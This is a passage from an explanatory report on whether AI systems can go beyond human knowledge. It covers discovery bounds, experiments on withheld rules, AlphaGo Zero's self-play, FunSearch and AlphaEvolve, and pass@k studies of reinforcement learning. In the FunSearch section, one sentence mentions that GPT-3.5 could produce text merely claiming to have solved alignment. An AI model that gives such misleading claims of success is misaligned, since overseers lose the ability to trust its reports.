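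discoveries ≥ α × (1 − ρ) × (M − c − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n))

The number m increases with the ratio of false statements to true ones. If α is 20 percent and a quarter of the model's unseen output misses the frontier, the expected share of discoveries in the example model's output is at least 0.2 × 0.75 × 10 = 1.5 percent. When all of its unseen output misses the frontier, the lower bound falls to zero, which is the situation Kalai and Vempala described.

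In Kalai and Vempala's theory, a large share of facts that appear only once in the data means that a calibrated model will make many errors. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' theory, it also means that the source still contains much that hasn't been seen, including discoveries. As the researchers acknowledge, nobody has a good way to measure α and β for a real science, so the formulas can't yet give a numerical limit for chemistry or medicine.

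### A limit on unfiltered output

The 5 percent ceiling applies to everything the model writes, before anyone selects from it. It does not limit how many discoveries someone can obtain by asking repeatedly and testing the answers. If 5 percent of outputs are discoveries, a person with a reliable test will find about one in every 20 outputs, though some may be repeats. By discarding the outputs that fail the test, that person can keep only true statements. Consistent with this, Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce errors while the model still produces new statements.

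The ceiling also rises when a model is worse calibrated, because the calibration error c is added in the upper bound. With an error of 20 percentage points, the ceiling in the example is 0.5 × (10 + 20) = 15 percent. A model that wrote only its most plausible frontier statements would be badly calibrated, but up to half of its output could be discoveries. Training that rewards correct new answers could push a model in this direction, so a system built from a faithful imitator could exceed the imitator's ceiling.

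### Predicting new materials and DNA changes

Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether having more facts that appear only once in the training data leads to more discoveries. They trained two models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b-it, on materials from the November 2024 version of the Materials Project, a public database. They then tested the models on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version, after both models' original training data ended. Each question gave the elements in a material, several of its properties, and the positions of its atoms, but not which element was at each position. The model had to supply the exact formula.

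The researchers built training sets in which the share of once-seen cases ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In a first stage, the models learned from 10,000 examples to give formulas directly. In a second, they learned from 4,000 examples that included written reasoning by another model, Claude Opus 5. Discoveries increased with the share of once-seen cases for both models and after both stages. For gpt-oss-20b, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts gave the right formula was:

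| Information in the question | 0% once-seen | 50% once-seen | 100% once-seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| With atom positions | 21.3% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Without atom positions | 13.9% | 15.3% | 20.6% |

The gain across the full range was 6.5 percentage points with the atom positions and 6.7 without them, mostly in the upper half of the range. The model's success therefore depended partly on detailed hints about the answer, but the effect of once-seen cases did not depend on them.

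The experiment doesn't test the upper bound directly, because the theorem counts statements that appear once, while the experiment counts chemical systems, or sets of elements, that appear once. Water and hydrogen peroxide, for example, belong to the same system. A training set in which no system appears only once can still consist of materials that each appear only once, which helps explain how a model trained on such a set found 21.3 percent of the formulas.

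The theorem also doesn't apply to the test materials, because they are from a later date. It assumes that the training data and the new facts come from the same distribution. On other materials from the 2024 database, training sets with more once-seen systems led to both more discoveries and more errors, as the theory predicts. On the 2025 materials, 98 to 99 percent of the models' output was new whatever the training set, and more of it was correct when the training set had more once-seen systems. The theory doesn't explain this result, which is better than the one it predicts.

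In the genomics experiment, the model received a 200-base DNA sequence and the change in gene activity that a single edit had caused in three types of human cell. It had to name the edit, its position and the new bases. A sequence counted as once-seen if it shared no more than 150 bases with any other training example. The first training stage used 20,000 examples and the second 4,000. Discoveries again rose steadily with the share of once-seen sequences, for both models, with either one attempt or 16.

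Three further tests on materials help to explain the effect:

- **Repetition:** When gpt-oss-20b went through the second-stage examples three or five times instead of once, its calibration error grew with the share of once-seen systems, and the gain in discoveries disappeared. This fits the lower bound, which subtracts calibration error from M.
- **Variety:** The researchers fixed the number of chemical systems at 5,000 and the number of examples at 10,000, and varied only how evenly the examples were spread. Discoveries still increased with the share of once-seen systems, so the number of different systems cannot be the whole explanation.
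- **Other subjects:** Adding DNA examples with more once-seen sequences generally improved the results on materials, but only if the training also included materials. Models trained on DNA alone did much worse, and the share of once-seen sequences made no difference.

In all these tests, discovery meant recovering an answer already in a database. This standard is strict, since a different formula that met the same requirements would count as wrong. But it is also generous, because the researchers could check the 16 attempts against an answer key, which a chemist looking for an unknown material would not have.

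### Recovering a rule from its consequences

The theory of the frontier assumes that a model can recognize which unseen statements are plausible. This assumption is hard to test in large models because researchers seldom know everything in the training text. In several experiments in 2026, researchers instead used small models and withheld something specific from the training text.

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) tested some critics' claim that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, only interpolate. Interpolating means predicting new cases from their resemblance to cases in the training data. Gray built a task on which methods that only interpolate provably fail.

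The task uses a row of 101 cells, each containing 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbors contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray withheld the result for one of them by giving the model no training signal wherever that pattern occurred.

Suppose the hidden pattern is 1-1-1, for which the result is 1. Changing any single cell reverses the result, so the three patterns most like 1-1-1 all point to the wrong answer. Three more patterns differ from it in two cells and have the right answer, and the last one differs in all three cells and has the wrong answer. If a method gives weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ to patterns that differ in one, two and three cells, the evidence for the right answer adds up to

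3w₂ − 3w₁ − w₃

A method that relies on similarity never finds evidence for the right answer, as long as it gives more similar patterns at least as much weight as less similar ones.

The transformer could learn the missing result indirectly because it predicted four steps in a row, using each prediction as the input for the next. A wrong value for the hidden pattern caused errors one step later, in cells where Gray did score the predictions. In 80 short training runs, a two-layer transformer recovered the missing result 8 times. In 60 runs that lasted more than four times as long, on patterns where the short runs had mostly failed, it succeeded 47 times.

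Results on a different rule, with 8 of its 32 patterns hidden, show how much the indirect signal mattered. All ten runs succeeded when the model passed its exact probabilities from one step to the next. One in ten succeeded when it rounded them to 0 or 1 first, and none did when it predicted only a single step.

Gray also confirmed that two steps of data logically determine the hidden result in the odd-number task, while one step does not. The transformer therefore worked out a result that its training data implied but did not contain. This refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate by similarity. It doesn't show that they can find truths that their data don't determine, or that large language models learn this way from ordinary text.

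A second experiment was closer to how language models are trained. The model learned by next-token prediction to identify pairs of operations on whole numbers and write out the steps. Each training run withheld one of the 49 possible pairs of seven operations. On four withheld pairs that Gray studied closely, the model's average accuracy ranged from 28 to 73 percent, while the best similarity-based method reached at most 18 percent. The model's accuracy fell to between 6 and 33 percent when the training examples left out the intermediate steps. The model had seen each operation in other pairs, so it was combining familiar operations in a new way, much like combining facts from different experts.

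### Arithmetic without zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) withheld a concept, zero, instead of a combination. They trained models on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, in which zero was never a number on the left or the whole answer. The models saw the symbol 0 only as the last digit of answers such as 10. They were then tested on problems such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

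None of the models generalized to zero, although they all learned the other sums. The main models were about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The researchers had first trained some of them on English text stripped of mathematical symbols and nearly all numerals. Two larger models with a billion parameters also failed.

A few examples containing zero made a large difference. When 64 of the 10,000 training problems included zero, a model already trained on English text answered more than 60 percent of the test problems correctly. With 1,024 such examples, its accuracy passed 90 percent. Models without this training needed roughly twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy. Training on English text evidently helped the models learn a mathematical idea, though the experiment doesn't show how.

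Zeng and colleagues also withheld each of the other digits in turn. Models did best on digits in the middle of the range, such as 4 and 5, and worst on 0 and 9. In base 8, the hardest digits were 0 and 7. One possible explanation is that the models did interpolate here, since a digit in the middle has more neighbors to learn from.

The failure is weaker evidence of a general limit than it may appear. To pass, a model had to answer 3 − 3 with 0, a symbol it had seen only at the end of numbers like 10. It received no feedback and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Nothing in Zeng and colleagues' training penalized a wrong idea of zero, whereas Gray's model had an indirect signal that penalized wrong guesses about the hidden pattern.

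### Programs unlike those in the training data

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Voigt, Habeck and Giesen, 2026) separates two kinds of novelty. The researchers listed about 7 million short programs that calculate one number from another, using up to six operations such as addition, square roots and sines. A model saw 1,000 pairs of inputs and outputs and had to write a program that produced the outputs from the inputs. The researchers accepted any program that gave the right output for every input, even if it differed from the original.

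The researchers mapped the programs in two ways, by the shape of their graphs and by the structure of their code. For each map, they trained models only on programs from the central 80 percent, then tested them on unseen programs from both the center and the outer 20 percent, which lay outside the range of the training examples.

The models solved 13.1 percent of problems on the first attempt whether the required behavior was familiar or unfamiliar. Unfamiliar code structure, however, reduced first-attempt success from 18.8 to 13.0 percent, a relative loss of about 30 percent. With ten attempts, the rates rose to 41.6 and 30.5 percent, a similar relative gap. The models were thus better at using familiar structures to produce new behavior than at writing programs with a new structure.

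The low scores also show that the task was hard even within the training range. Larger models did better, but each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computing power, and the gap for new structures persisted. In several tests on unfamiliar distributions, the problems that models solved were closer to their training examples than the ones they failed. Voigt and colleagues did not test models that reason in writing before they answer.

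Still, the models solved on the first attempt about one in eight problems beyond the structural range of their training data, so that range was not a strict boundary. Voigt and colleagues propose combining such models with evolutionary search, which changes existing programs, tests the results and keeps the ones that work. The model would supply combinations of familiar parts, and the search would introduce structures that the model rarely produces by itself.

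## Self-play and search in games and programs

The standard counterexamples to the claim that AI cannot exceed human consensus come from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and the player who controls more of the board wins. With about 250 legal moves per turn and 150 turns per game, there are roughly 10^360 possible sequences of play, too many for any computer to examine. But the rules determine who won, whatever experts think of the moves, so a program that plays many games can obtain information that is not in any human record.

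### From imitating players to beating them

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built its first strong Go program, AlphaGo, partly by imitation. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how they trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an internet server. The network gave each legal move a probability, and in new positions its most probable move matched the human player's 57 percent of the time.

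The researchers then improved a copy of this network by reinforcement learning. The copy played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from games it won more likely and the moves from games it lost less likely. It then won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. Neither network searched ahead, so the gain came from training to win instead of training to imitate people.

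Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position. When it trained on human games, it mostly memorized the results, with an error of 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a different game the program played against itself, and the error on new positions fell to 0.234.

The full AlphaGo program searched ahead, and it played better when the imitation network proposed the moves to examine than when the stronger, retrained network did. Silver, Huang and colleagues presume this is because people choose from a range of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none.

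### Move 37

In March 2016 a later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo left a group of stones in one area to play somewhere unexpected. DeepMind co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. In *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*, Snell (2016) quotes Fan Hui as saying, "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move."

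Google reported after the match that a person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. Fan Hui explains on Google Arts & Culture that this figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo thus estimated what people would play, but chose its move based on the chance of winning. This version of AlphaGo was first trained on human games, so it is a direct counterexample to the claim that a system trained on human data can't go beyond it.

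Move 37's low probability doesn't explain why it was good, since many terrible moves are just as unlikely. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win, also had a 1 in 10,000 chance, according to Google. A program that only sampled from the imitation network would play move 37 about once in 10,000 tries, and would play some blunders just as often. AlphaGo's search and its estimates of who would win allowed it to distinguish the move from those blunders. One victory is weak evidence about a single move, and results over many games are better evidence that self-play found something people had missed.

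### How AlphaGo Zero learned without human games

Those results came the next year from AlphaGo Zero, which started with random play and used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a loop with four steps:

1. **Propose:** A neural network looks at the position. It gives each move a probability p and predicts the result as a value v, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.
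2. **Search:** The program explores possible continuations in 1,600 simulations and produces a new set of move probabilities, π.
3. **Check:** The program chooses moves according to π until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. **Retrain:** Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.

Apart from a small term that discourages overfitting, the training loss for each position is

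(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where the sum runs over all moves. The second part is the cross-entropy loss, which language models also minimize in pretraining. AlphaGo Zero's network is therefore still an imitator, but it imitates the choices of its own search instead of people's choices.

For the loop to work, the search has to choose better moves than the network alone. Each simulation follows the move with the highest value of

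Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations run so far, n is the number that followed this move, and c is a constant. The second term favors moves that have a high probability from the network or that few simulations have followed.

Suppose there are only two legal moves, and the network gives the usual one a probability of 99 percent and an odd one 1 percent. The usual move leads to positions worth 0.1, and the odd move to positions worth 0.5. If c is 1 and an untried move has a Q of zero, the first 260 or so simulations all follow the usual move. By then the odd move's bonus is large enough for the search to try it, and because its value is higher, the remaining 1,340 simulations follow it too. Early in a game, π is proportional to these counts, so training pushes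 the network's probability for the odd move from 1 percent toward 84 percent.

The next round starts from this improved network, so its search examines better moves and evaluates positions more accurately. A round can improve on the last because the search applies the game's rules to work out the consequences of a move, which the network's initial estimate may have got wrong. The results of finished games also correct the value estimates. If the network overrates a type of position, the program will lose from such positions more often than predicted, and training will lower the estimate.

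Improvement isn't guaranteed in every round, so the researchers tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far. The new network replaced the best one only if it won more than 55 percent of the games.

The search can also miss a good move if the network assigns it a very low probability. If that probability were 1 in 10,000, the search would need about a million simulations to try the move once. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero therefore mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities at the start of each search, giving the noise a weight of 25 percent. This let the program test such moves.

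### How much self-play and search added

After playing 4.9 million games against itself over three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. The margin can't all be credited to dropping human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate test, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that two design changes each added about 600 points to the program's Elo rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75 percent of their games.

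AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and used some human-designed features. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89 games to 11.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design as the three-day version, using only human games. It predicted professional players' moves better than the self-taught network did, with 54.3 percent correct against 49.0 percent, but it was worse at Go. When both networks played with search, the self-taught one was winning within 24 hours of starting training.

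The two papers also measured how much search adds to a network's strength:

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, on one machine (2016) | 1,517 | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days (2017) | 3,055 | 5,185 |

Search greatly improved both programs. But even without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using search on many machines. After retraining, the network could directly choose moves that it once needed a search to find.

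AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences that professionals use, then shifted to variations they had not known. It learned about "ladders", in which one player chases the other's stones across the board, only late in its training, although human beginners learn about them early.

DeepMind then generalized the method in AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi from their rules. Hassabis writes that it mastered chess within hours and beat the best specialized programs of the time. By contrast, the small models that Zhang and colleagues trained to imitate chess players never rated much above an average player. The systems differed in size and design as well as training, but only AlphaZero could test whether an unfamiliar move worked.

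### Language models that propose programs

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no human text, so they are not exact counterexamples to the claim about human text. DeepMind's FunSearch is a closer counterexample because its proposals came from a language model. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). They used Codey, a model trained on text and code, without training it further on the problems they wanted to solve.

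One of these problems was to find large cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2, with no three points on a line. Three points count as a line if their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of three. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding (2,2) would break the rule, because it is on a line with (0,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians know the size of the largest cap set only up to six dimensions.

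The researchers wrote a program that starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. The language model wrote only the function that assigns priorities. An evaluator ran each version and scored it by the size of the resulting set. FunSearch stored the working versions in a database, showed the model two of the better ones in order of score, and asked it to write the next one.

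This procedure uses imitation in the same way as Hubinger and colleagues' conditioning, by creating a context in which the most natural continuation is the desired one, here a further improvement on two existing programs. But a priority function scores higher only if it produces a larger set, whereas GPT-3.5 could produce text that merely claimed to have solved the alignment problem.

After about a million samples, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any previously known. The model could not have copied this answer from its training text, because nobody had found it. Anyone can check the result by confirming, for each of the 130,816 pairs of points, that the third point on their line is not in the set. However, Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that mathematicians had no consensus on how large cap sets can get, so the result added to human knowledge without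 contradicting expert opinion.

### AlphaEvolve and 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, the successor introduced by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), uses several language models to revise code directly. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns software for computing on encrypted data, describes the same basic loop. The models suggest changes, the system compiles and scores the resulting programs, and only correct, high-scoring programs return to the database. The system also keeps some variety among these programs so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

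AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The textbook method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4-by-4 matrix is a 2-by-2 arrangement of 2-by-2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

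A method of this kind lists 48 products. Each multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and further weights combine the products into the answer. A computer checks the method by multiplying everything out. Each of the 16 entries in the answer then has a coefficient for each of the 256 ways to pair an entry from the first matrix with one from the second, for a total of 4,096 coefficients. The method is correct if the right 64 coefficients are 1 and all the others are 0.

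AlphaEvolve found these weights indirectly, by improving a program that searches for them through gradual adjustment. It started from a minimal version and made changes that included the program's starting values and its measure of error. According to Google DeepMind, these improvements took 15 mutations, or rounds of changes.

A simplified calculation shows why scoring each change helps. Suppose all 15 changes are necessary, and a model proposes each one once in 100 attempts. It would need about 10^30 attempts to propose all 15 at once. If the evaluator rewards each useful change and the system keeps it, about 1,500 attempts are enough. Real searches are less orderly, because some changes help only in combination with others.

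Reducing 49 multiplications to 48 saves only 2 percent, but the saving grows when the method is applied repeatedly to blocks within blocks. For 256-by-256 matrices, it takes about 5.3 million multiplications instead of 5.8 million, or 8 percent fewer. This doesn't necessarily make software faster, since a computer also has to add numbers and move them around. The result improved on a figure that had stood for 56 years, although nobody had proved that 49 was the minimum.

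*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The system matched the best known answer to most of them and improved on it for several. Because AlphaEvolve tests particular cases, it can find a record answer without explaining what happens in general. A talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences describes a partial remedy, in which AlphaEvolve generalizes its results into a formula for all cases and other AI systems sometimes help with the reasoning and proof.

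Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or exceeded AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks and showed that models with public weights can do well in this kind of loop. *CVEvolve* (2026) extends the approach to the processing of scientific data. These results suggest that the method doesn't depend on one company's language model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had also found that FunSearch's results didn't depend much on the choice of model, as long as the model had trained on enough code.

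### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalize from such systems in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many tasks but probably can't make it superhuman at many important ones. Their reasons are that new theorems and technologies lie outside existing human data, and that developers are running out of human data good enough to improve strong systems. They propose that AI learn mainly from the results of its own actions.

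They also criticize training on human preferences. They write that a system usually faces "an impenetrable ceiling" when experts score its actions before seeing the consequences, because it cannot discover strategies that the experts undervalue. They want rewards based on consequences instead. People can still provide these, for example by eating a cake and reporting how it turned out rather than judging the recipe in advance.

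Silver and Sutton's historical argument resembles Felin and Holweg's example of the model of 1633. A system that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without such contact with the world, Silver and Sutton write, a system will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". They largely agree with Felin and Holweg about the limits of imitation, but they think machines can run the experiments too.

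DeepMind's AlphaProof, an example from mathematics, started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks each step. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The human proofs gave it a starting point, and feedback from the checker let it go further.

It is too strong to call the limit set by human feedback "impenetrable" in general, because people can often recognize a better answer than they could have written, as they did with machine-written summaries. The word does fit when the raters share a mistake. Even then, feedback from the world removes the limit only if the system sometimes proposes the better action and can detect that it was better.

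Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier self-play systems did not extend from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. They answer that many real-world results can be measured, such as exam scores, energy use and heart rates. A system could combine the measurements relevant to a user's goal and adjust the combination over time based on the user's satisfaction.

This would provide more feedback, but of lower quality than the result of a Go game. Exam scores measure only part of what a student has learned. Silver and Sutton also suggest rewarding a system for reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but the level changes slowly and depends on many other causes, so it would be a poor measure of any one action's effect. If the reward is then corrected according to the user's satisfaction, the user's mistaken beliefs can influence the reward again.

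### What happens without cheap, exact rules

Unlike most subjects, Go has rules that determine exactly who won a finished game and let a program work out the consequences of a move without making it. These rules allowed AlphaGo Zero to play about 19 games a second during its three days of training. In medicine, a researcher can't try a treatment on the same patient many times and then choose the best outcome.

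The time a check takes matters even when the check is reliable. FunSearch typically ran 150 evaluators at once. If each test takes a minute, they can test a million programs in less than five days. If each test were an experiment lasting a day, the same search would take 18 years. A better source of proposals would need fewer tests, but the search would still have to wait for their results.

One success is enough to refute the claim that AI can never go beyond what people know, but these limits restrict how far anyone can generalize from the successes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues restrict FunSearch to problems that are hard to solve but easy to evaluate. Google Research's *AI as a research partner*, which describes AlphaEvolve's use in theoretical computer science, likewise requires either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to confirm the result.

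People can sometimes make a problem checkable by designing a test for it, though this can be hard work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. Some of what they knew about their problem became explicit only when they saw the system's early results.

The choice of test also determines whether a system can go beyond the consensus. Suppose a system searches for a better method of dating bones. If its score depends on agreement with published ages, it will do best by reproducing the ages archaeologists already accept, including the wrong ones. If its score depends on samples of known age, such as wood dated by counting tree rings, it can find a method that contradicts the published ages. The second test works only if bones behave enough like the samples, which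 someone has to establish separately.

It is unclear how to test for some kinds of originality. Hassabis regards move 37 as a glimpse of creativity, but thinks true invention would mean devising a game as deep and elegant as Go. A program could check that a new game has consistent rules and that neither side always wins. People would probably have to play the game for years to find out whether it is worth studying, and their verdict would depend partly on taste.

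## Telling an imitation ceiling from a capability ceiling

A wrong answer from a language model doesn't show which ceiling the model has reached. The model may give the right answer once in a thousand attempts, or so rarely that no practical number of attempts would produce it. Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing one thing at a time. They can let the model make more attempts, add a verifier, reward correct attempts in further training, or train the model on different data.

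The imitation ceiling applies only while people select outputs for their resemblance to the training data. If adding a verifier is enough to get the right answer, the model could already produce it, and the selection method was the obstacle. If the answer appears only after further training, the capability ceiling was higher than sampling alone suggested. If none of the four changes helps, the question may be beyond the capability ceiling, though someone may still find a better method.

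### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt at a question is correct with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose p, the chance of a correct answer on each attempt, is 0.001. A person who asks once will almost never see the correct answer. In 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. Raising that chance to 90 percent takes 2,302 attempts.

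| Chance that one attempt is correct | pass@64 | pass@256 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 47% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 23% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.3% | 1% |

Someone still has to find the correct answer among the 1,000. If the most common wrong answer has a probability of 60 percent, it gets about 600 votes and the correct answer gets about one, so a majority vote discards the correct answer. A verifier that never makes mistakes keeps the correct answer whenever it appears.

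If only about one attempt in 1,000 is correct, a verifier that accepts 1 percent of wrong answers will pass about ten wrong answers for every right one. An answer that passes is therefore right only about 9 percent of the time. For most passing answers to be right, the verifier must accept fewer than about one in 1,000 wrong answers.

### What rewarding success does

Reinforcement learning depends on the same arithmetic, because it can reward a correct answer only after the model has produced one. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times and each attempt gets a reward r, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to its score:

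(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

With one success in eight attempts, the success scores 2.65 and each failure −0.38. If all eight fail, each scores zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems. When each attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, eight attempts include a success only 0.8 percent of the time. Even over 20 rounds of eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 15 percent.

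Many recipes also penalize the model for moving away from its starting version, as preference tuning does. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that such training mainly reweights responses the starting model could already give. A verifier has no typicality bias, so the preference-tuning formula simplifies to a weight of p × exp(r/β), where p is the response's starting probability, r is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not, and β is the strength of the penalty. Reweighting can make a rare correct answer the default, but it leaves an extremely rare one practically out of reach. If β is 0.1, a correct answer that starts at 0.1 percent ends at about 96 percent, while one that starts at one in ten billion ends at about two in a million.

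### The case that training adds no new abilities

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with a verifier. They tested models from several families, including Qwen and Llama, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better when given one attempt, but the base models typically caught up and then overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

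The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
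| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, training nearly tripled the model's success rate with a single attempt but lowered its success rate with 256 attempts by about five points. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had also solved all but one of those.

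Yue and colleagues conclude that current training of this kind makes a model's existing solutions easier to sample but does not add new ones. They contrast it with AlphaGo Zero, which started with random play and kept improving. A language model can write far more sequences than Go has moves, so it relies on pretraining to produce anything sensible. Attempts that depart from its pretraining usually earn no reward.

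Their evidence that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model is thin, because they examined responses to only two problems. The base model also did not always lead. With Reinforce++, another training method, pass@256 on the new problems was 69.7 percent, slightly above the base model's 69.1 percent.

Other groups have found a similar pattern. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) report that, across the benchmark results they studied, more questions lost a correct solution after training than gained one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning, describes a test with 64 attempts at each of 30 problems. The base model solved 20 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those same 20 and no others.

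### What pass@k can and cannot show

A high pass@k shows that a model can reach correct final answers within k attempts, but not that it reasoned correctly. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1,000 of 63 percent. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to produce the right answer by accident, so it stops at 32 attempts.

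To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that looked easy to guess, then read the base model's reasoning on the hardest ones it had still solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. Their programming results are also hard to attribute to luck, because a guessed program would almost never pass all the tests. Guessing may inflate some of the base models' mathematics scores, but it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

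A large enough k also makes all models look the same. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that pass@k approaches 100 percent as k grows if a model has any chance of solving each problem. A model that uses softmax without truncation meets this condition for any answer that fits within its output limit. The paper instead proposes measuring the share of problems that a model solves in at least a chosen fraction of its attempts. If that fraction is one in ten, a model gets no credit for a problem it solves once in 1,000 attempts.

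Compute limits k, the number of attempts at each problem. Yue and colleagues allowed each attempt up to 16,384 tokens, so 1,024 attempts at one problem could require 16.8 million tokens. Researchers often stop at 64 or 256 attempts, which can make a problem the model rarely solves look like one it can't solve. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 53 percent chance of failing all 64.

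Average scores can also hide newly solvable problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the average fell.

Their explanation is that most training goes to problems the model can already solve. If one of eight attempts succeeds, p is probably around 1/8, so pass@256 is already almost exactly 100 percent. More training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it does narrow the range of solutions the model produces. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

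Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems with no success in eight attempts. They gave every wrong attempt a negative score, which made the answers already tried less likely and others more likely. On the 2025 AIME, pass@256 rose from 53.3 percent for the base model to 63.3 percent, a gain of three problems out of 30. On three larger benchmarks, the method matched the base model at 256 attempts or beat it by less than half a percentage point. It mostly prevented the losses that ordinary training causes, and the evidence that it added many new solutions is weak.

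### Evidence that training can build new procedures

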